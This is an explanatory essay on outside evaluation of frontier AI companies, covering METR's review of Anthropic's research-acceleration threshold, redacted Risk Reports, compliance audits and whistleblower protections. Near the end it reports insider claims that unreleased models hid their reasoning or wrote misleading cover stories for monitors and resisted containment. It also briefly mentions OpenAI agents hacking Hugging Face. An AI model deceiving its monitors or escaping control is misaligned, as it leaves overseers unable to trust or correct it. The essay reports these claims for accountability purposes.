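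In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto the team's conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

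Until then, METR had mostly reviewed documents Anthropic wrote. An embedded evaluator can look into things the company never thought to write about. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk directly to employees, and verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

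Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other companies may follow, because the signatories of a White House accord on superintelligence have voluntarily promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

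### How independent the reviewers are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants generally couldn't audit people they had dated or lived with.

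Anthropic's rules for external reviewers would exclude some of these cases, since they bar current partners and housemates. They don't bar former partners, former housemates or friends, and friendship is the more common problem in a small field. A reviewer might soften a criticism for a friend without noticing.

Money seems to be less of a problem with METR. It assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, although it acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models for its research. The access matters more to METR than the free use, because an organisation that studies the most advanced AI can't do much without access. A company that disliked a review could decline to arrange another.

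Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic is also paying it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. That could ease the shortage of evaluators, but it could also create many jobs that last only as long as AI companies are happy with the service.

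METR's record gives some evidence that it can resist pressure. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate while Anthropic held a veto, and it recommended the more critical version of its own review. But it accepted the conclusion that risk was low in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. The obvious explanation is that the conclusion was right, and nothing since has suggested otherwise. METR's record would look the same, though, if it were willing to criticise arguments but reluctant to call a model dangerous. We won't know until METR reviews a model that it considers high-risk and that the company badly wants to use.

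*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked several evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. These critics fear that evaluators will exaggerate the danger, whereas Gyges fears that they will understate it. Both could be right about different evaluators, and a company or government that wants a broadly trusted verdict might do best to hire reviewers who disagree about AI.

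Expert, independent reviewers would be hard to find at the moment. METR did not review the sections of Anthropic's February 2026 report on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to check whether AI research is an early warning for automation in those fields. The August 2026 report includes an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may find errors but adds no independence. Adding reviewers may not be enough, because *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found open questions about whether the science of testing is good enough.

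### Checking the argument or checking the conduct

METR's reviews mainly assess whether Anthropic's argument about risk is sound, not whether the company followed its procedures. A company can easily do well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic broke its policy when it finished some tests three days late, but the delay probably didn't affect anyone's safety. When it relied on the 16-person survey, it may have fully complied with its policy, which required it to publish its reasoning but couldn't require the reasoning to be good.

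METR's only question to Anthropic about compliance in October 2025 was whether any employee had reported a problem with the sabotage report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its policy related to sabotage, but METR could not verify this.

Anthropic promises a roughly annual compliance review but doesn't commit to publishing the result. Its detailed rules on conflicts of interest apply only to people who review Risk Reports, and the Trust doesn't have to approve the choice of reviewer. So Anthropic could hire a firm that earned most of its income from Anthropic, keep the findings private, and still comply.

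A good compliance audit, with access to emails and meeting notes, could settle questions that public documents can't. An auditor could find out when Anthropic's 30-day period for analysing a risky internal model began, or whether staff avoided making the determination that starts it. The auditor could also check whether 200 employees received the unredacted Risk Report and whether the external reviewer got it within a week. None of this requires expertise in misalignment, so an ordinary auditing firm could do much of the work and leave the few specialists free for harder questions.

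In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues examine how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They consider who could do the review, what the reviewer should see, how to assess compliance, what to publish, when to do the review and how the company should act on the findings. For each question they suggest a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start at low cost. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage the company's reputation. Companies would want to avoid that damage, but a review that couldn't cause it would put little pressure on them to comply.

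*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security and also judge their practices against outside standards. It defines four levels of assurance, the lowest being a time-limited audit of a particular system and the highest being continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. METR's 2025 review was far below the highest level, since it depended on Anthropic answering the checklist honestly. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote audits of this kind.

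### Auditing a vague promise

An audit can't make up for a weak framework. If a company has promised to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor can confirm only that the right people met and decided the risk was small enough. The public might then read a clean audit as evidence that the model is safe, which would be worse than having no audit. The auditor could reduce this danger by listing the promises that were too vague to check, which would also give the company some reason to rewrite them.

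Cotra thinks the enthusiasm for auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are so imprecise. She adds that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have evaluators investigate those questions themselves, as scientists would, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own opinions, other companies could copy what works, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

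This would partly solve the problem of independence, because readers who could see METR's evidence wouldn't need to trust its judgement. But they would still have to trust METR to report the evidence honestly. Cotra also accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which she worked on, has an appendix on its methods but doesn't include its prompts or code.

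Companies have an understandable reason to resist. Anthropic said its November redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors, and detailed evidence about the pace of a company's research would probably help them too. A possible compromise is to give the full evidence to a second evaluator with no connection to the first, who could publish whether they reached the same conclusion. The company would give up little secrecy, but this would require more qualified evaluators than there are now.

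## The dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold

The evidence that Anthropic redacted in November 2026 bears on whether AI has sped up the company's own research enough to cross a threshold in its policy. In August Anthropic told the public that the speedup was still too small. METR then examined the company's internal data, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen that data, concluded from public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

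### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold covers AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess than others such as weapons development, and thinks faster AI research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers in its policy.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is a replacement test, which its models pass if they can do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Nobody in this dispute thinks they can. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November Anthropic wrote that the newer Mythos 5.2 didn't seem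 close to replacing its researchers either.

The dispute is over the other way to reach the threshold, a doubling test. The test requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

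Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would give a gain of about 81-fold, so a company moving at double the pace makes that gain in one year. If its computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress.

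Readers could take the threshold's February 2026 wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant doubling the pace of progress. Doubling productivity is a much easier test, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

The choice of reading may have determined whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024 (Kwa 2026). In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic would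 have crossed a threshold based on productivity by the summer. Anthropic kept the more demanding reading, which fits the threshold's purpose better because the danger comes from how quickly the models improve.

### What Anthropic published in August, and what it kept back

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the models it had on 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but argued this with less conviction than before because its models had saturated its best tests. It therefore relied on leading indicators, which are signs of faster research that appear before the resulting models do. METR (2026) had recommended this kind of evidence in its May review of the previous report, so Anthropic may have been following that advice.

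Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. It was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had other causes, though it believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

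The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets out the differences that METR disclosed.

| Source | How much research had accelerated |
|---|---|
| Public Risk Report | By less than a factor of 2 |
| Private version | Best estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded 2 |
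| METR's calculation from figures in the private version | 1.97, on one leading indicator |

In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would turn a ninefold yearly gain into about 76-fold, just short of the 81-fold that counts as doubling. Anthropic's public statement was true, but it would also have been true at an acceleration of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic also left out its own view that it might already have passed two, which would have been more useful than anything else in the section to a reader judging how close the company was to the threshold.

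METR concluded in its review of 5 November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, as Anthropic had argued, but that the "early warning threshold" had plausibly been crossed by then. These findings are compatible, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed.

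METR could correct the public impression only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't requested an external review of the August report.

### METR's estimate of the pace

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's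 records of how they performed.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result, and may not apply to open-ended work such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic uses its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The table converts METR's estimates into the terms of the policy's example, assuming the same ninefold baseline applies.

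| Estimate | Acceleration | Yearly gain in the policy's example |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65-fold (27 to 470) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising | 81-fold (17 to 729) |

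The interval around 1.9 understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes and what it assumes about how hard the tasks are, and most of the alternative choices fit the data about equally well. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

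METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the recent pace with the average over about a year and a half, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period before AI was contributing much. If that period was, say, 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. So even a precise estimate from METR wouldn't by itself have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

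Unreleased models made a permanent change of pace look more likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued as before. The internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

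### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, a figure it called subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more of them.

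If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.7 times the old pace. That would fall short of a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace. But Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and an 80% share would easily satisfy that requirement.

Staff gave much higher figures when they judged their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

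The poll figure may still be consistent with a doubling of progress, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would need to be. Computing power contributes to progress independently of researchers, so if it grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

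Cotra adds that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up sooner. After several months at the new pace, the required speedup might be about ten times. Staff reported a similar figure, 12 times, but both numbers are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to go public while METR finished its work, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be held legally liable. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on the threshold.

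In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

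Cotra published her reading on 6 November, between the second and third versions. She argued that METR's findings matched what the policy described, because METR had found a doubling and had judged AI to be the main reason it was continuing. She stressed that she was speaking for herself and hadn't worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted text.

Her conclusion is reasonable but goes somewhat further than the public evidence. In the policy, the word "plausible" applies to the cause of the doubling, and the doubling itself must be something Anthropic observes or expects. The central estimate is 1.9 and the range runs from well below two to well above it, so an outsider could say only that Anthropic had perhaps an even chance of having already doubled its pace.

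The case is stronger if expectations count. Cotra fears that the acceleration will compound as better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. This would lead to superintelligence within a year, by what she calls a naive extrapolation. Even someone who doesn't accept that extrapolation can expect a company at 1.9 and speeding up to pass two soon.

Four days later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion as Cotra on this second ground, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations rather than what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published a system card for Mythos 5.2 saying that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements don't conflict, because the system card's is about one model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

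Relying on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, it is too late to govern the research behind them. But the policy doesn't say how soon the doubling must be expected, or how confident the company must be. In August Anthropic had a private estimate just below two and better models on the way, and it didn't declare the threshold met. It could defend this decision because it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it could probably have defended the opposite decision too. Anthropic therefore has a lot of freedom to choose the date on which it crosses the threshold, even though the 81-fold example makes the threshold look exact.

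### What crossing the threshold changes

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause, slow down or hold back a model. The policy lists five plans for this stage.

Anthropic will complete ambitious research projects on defending itself against the best-resourced attackers. It will reach a state of "eyes on everything", keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude. It will assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings. It will outdo the participants in its reward programme at finding ways round its safeguards, as it says it already does. It will report on all of this in its Risk Reports, subject to external review.

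Anthropic warned investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it may lose sight of processes that then become hard for people to understand or control. The logging matters most for this danger. Complete logs would at least leave a record to examine, though Anthropic plans to have AI do much of the examining.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its list of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy. It had therefore promised most of these steps whether or not it crossed the threshold. The 14-day wait it adopted in November does more to slow a feedback loop than anything on the list, but it isn't part of the policy.

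The clearest new duty should be compulsory external review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. But that duty applies only to reports on models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met because of future models. It could argue that the duty doesn't apply yet because no current model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic may not take this view, since it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", but the policy doesn't clearly rule out that reading.

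Anthropic left the definition unchanged after crossing the threshold, and the July version of its policy was still current on 2 December. Crossing the threshold had so few consequences that the company had little reason to change the definition.

### What readers still couldn't check

In its broader assessment, METR listed the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Anthropic's redactions affect every part of the doubling test.

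| Part of the test | What the public can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has doubled, or will | Estimates from the benchmark index | Most of METR's strongest evidence, including forecasts for future models |
| Automation is plausibly a large part of the reason | METR's rough figure of 80% and some remarks from interviews | METR's reasons for thinking AI is sustaining the pace, according to Cotra |
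| The trend is likely to bring more acceleration | METR's finding of no clear bottleneck | The analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz |

Anthropic's forecasts are the most serious omission, because it based its determination on them. It hasn't told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some forecasts, but its assessment came out five days before the determination and doesn't evaluate it.

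Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help competitors go faster. This reason is stronger than usual for a threshold about the speed of AI progress, because publishing the evidence might increase the danger. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even publishing all the evidence might not have settled the dispute, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

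Disclosure still changed what informed outsiders believed. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people. The story also reached a general audience through AP (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

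It is harder to say whether outside scrutiny changed Anthropic's own conclusion, and only people inside the company would know. Three days before METR published, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. By then METR had been questioning Anthropic's staff for weeks, and the company must have seen METR's text to redact it. But Anthropic may equally have changed its mind because of newer models.

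The correction also came late. Sixteen weeks after the date the August report covers, METR said Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by that date. A company progressing at double the old pace does in sixteen weeks what used to take about seven months. During those weeks, Anthropic's staff could use internal models the public hadn't heard of, including to work on those models' successors.

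Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could read the forecasts in confidence, which would address the worry about competitors. They would probably need help from a group like METR to evaluate the forecasts.

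## What employees and former employees can reveal

Anthropic's policy requires it to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. If it did so in August 2026, at least 200 people could have noticed that the public version gave a more reassuring picture of how much the company's research had sped up. The public learned of this only in November, from METR.

Employees also see things that a reviewer may never ask about, such as which team gets the computing power, whether the tests finished before the launch date became final, and how executives responded to a warning. They are often the only people who know whether the company kept a promise about its internal conduct.

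### Where an employee can take a concern

| Channel | What can follow | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal hotline | The company investigates and may fix the problem | The company investigates itself, and outsiders may never hear about it |
| The board | Directors can overrule or remove executives | Directors get much of their information from those executives |
| A regulator | Officials may demand documents or seek a penalty | The law protects only some staff and some kinds of report |
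| The press | Public pressure, sometimes within days | The employee may breach a confidentiality agreement, and readers can't judge an anonymous source |
| Resignation | Public attention and more freedom to criticise | The employee loses access and usually still has to keep company secrets |

An employee who thinks the chief executive is the problem needs a board willing to act, and OpenAI may not have one. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that allies of the chief executive, Sam Altman, now fill the board that once had the power to fire him.

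### What Anthropic promises its staff

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. This improves on the process Anthropic described in 2024, which sent anonymous reports to the officer, who also approves models and interprets the policy.

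Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms, keep a record and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports, so managers can't keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. If Anthropic confirms a report of a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public. It could confirm a serious breach and keep it private, unless the breach also changed a practice that its next Risk Report has to cover.

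The detailed rules are in a separate document. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help, because much of the policy depends on judgement and employees may be unsure whether they have anything to report. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed the rules and found that they cover only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. AIWI also thought that research partners and evaluation organisations could use the channel, which would presumably include METR.

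Non-disparagement terms forbid someone to criticise a company. Anthropic also promises not to use them in a way that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone it offers an agreement with such a clause can still reveal that the clause exists. The ordinary duty of confidentiality still applies, so a former employee who can say that Anthropic tested a model carelessly may not be free to publish the test logs.

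OpenAI's general policy on raising concerns has been public since October 2024, and its Preparedness Framework allows any employee to report violations of the framework through that policy. In the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and take corrective action. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. That is less than the full report that Anthropic promises to at least 200 people. OpenAI's framework doesn't promise the board regular updates on complaints.

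Google's public code of conduct explains how staff can report misconduct and forbids retaliation. But Google DeepMind's 2025 framework doesn't describe a channel for reporting breaches of the framework itself.

None of the three companies promises in its framework to publish how many reports it receives. A count of zero would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to complain.

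### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week, the company began releasing former employees from the terms. *Vox* had obtained the documents, which helps explain why OpenAI gave way so quickly.

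OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with former employees didn't violate any safety framework, but they meant that outsiders who had heard few complaints from those employees couldn't conclude that the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own past agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public, even with confidential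 information, if those channels failed. Anthropic's current policy meets some of these requests, but it doesn't name an independent outside recipient or accept that staff may publish confidential material as a last resort.

In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Insiders also disclosed that the team got about 1% to 2%, according to the *New Yorker*'s reporting, as summarised by Tech Brew. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this from a system card. OpenAI could say that it had time left to meet the pledge, but it dissolved the team within a year.

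Jan Leike, who had led the team with a colleague, resigned in May 2024. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). This is a serious charge from someone in a position to know, but it is harder to check than the figure for computing power. OpenAI could refute that figure by publishing its records, but no record could settle whether safety had taken a back seat.

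A less detailed complaint concerned the tests on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released that May. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet its launch date, and an anonymous employee told the paper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. A rushed test may still satisfy a framework that sets no minimum time for testing.

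### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately replied to Huamani's request for comment.

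The next day Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), but he feared that competition would make it cut corners in future. His testimony slightly favours Anthropic on the narrow question of compliance. It is weak evidence, because he had been there for only four months and worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, so he might not have seen a breach even if one had occurred.

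Coxon published no documents and gave no specific examples of negligence, which Forlini (2026) criticised in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She gave him credit for leaving two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Leaving when he did is some evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong.

Some of the most informative replies came from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is an important admission about how prepared the company is, but it doesn't show that Anthropic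 breached its policy, which never promised that such a plan would exist by now.

David Robinson was better placed to comment on compliance. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If a system card had misrepresented a test, he might well have known. But the passages of his *Atlantic* essay quoted in news reports don't accuse OpenAI of falsifying a report or breaking its framework.

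Robinson objected that OpenAI finds problems largely by releasing a model and seeing what goes wrong, then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also wrote that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to build in layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that a single mistake can't cause a disaster.

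A safety staffer who quit OpenAI complained that the company moves from launch to launch too fast to be careful enough. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security around research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This doesn't directly answer his complaint, which could be correct even if OpenAI had followed its framework exactly.

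### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. News reports said an outside AI safety organisation had received the information. A congressman suggested that OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) pointed out that nobody had established what the researchers shared or whether it concerned a safety problem.

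Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed OpenAI's account in an open letter to its safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They also alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders, and feared it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied all this, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

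Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the information and OpenAI's rules for handling it. But the dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the company Hugging Face. A reviewer relies on people like him to explain the data and suggest what else to ask for. If his former colleagues think an unplanned conversation could get them fired, they may answer METR's questions but volunteer nothing. A written rule on what staff may share with approved reviewers would protect both the company's secrets and the reviews.

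### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November, more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some of the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

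OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the delay in training one of its recent models.

In Mills's report, the sources don't accuse either company of breaking its framework, but their account gives outsiders good reason to ask about particular clauses. Has Anthropic determined that one of these models is risky enough to start its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis, and if so, when? Has OpenAI decided whether any of these models reaches a Critical threshold?

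Two dozen sources are much better than one, but they don't show how common the doubts are. If the two companies had 5,000 employees between them, that would be about one in 200, and some of the sources may not be employees. Satisfied staff have little reason to call a journalist, while worried staff may keep quiet to protect their jobs or equity, so the sample could overstate or understate the doubts.

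Open letters reduce this problem a little, because they show how many people will put their names to a concern. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the alarm extended beyond a few unhappy employees. But a letter that so many people can sign is unlikely to include details such as which company skipped which test.

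Repetition can also make testimony look stronger than it is. *The OpenAI Files*, published by two watchdog groups in 2025, collects many concerns about the company from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters (Fortune, 2025). Such a collection makes patterns easier to see, but several of its entries may rely on the same few people.

Forlini's demand for emails and screenshots is understandable, but an employee who published them could face a lawsuit. A vague warning may therefore come from someone with no evidence or from someone who can't safely show it. If a regulator with the power to demand documents will listen, though, an employee doesn't have to convince the public.

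### Whom California protects

SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI companies from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it that hurts people. This probably covers a member of a team that tests for dangerous capabilities, but not a pre-training researcher like Coxon.

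An employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The second ground matters most for safety frameworks, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. An employee can therefore report a breach of the framework without having to prove that anyone was in danger.

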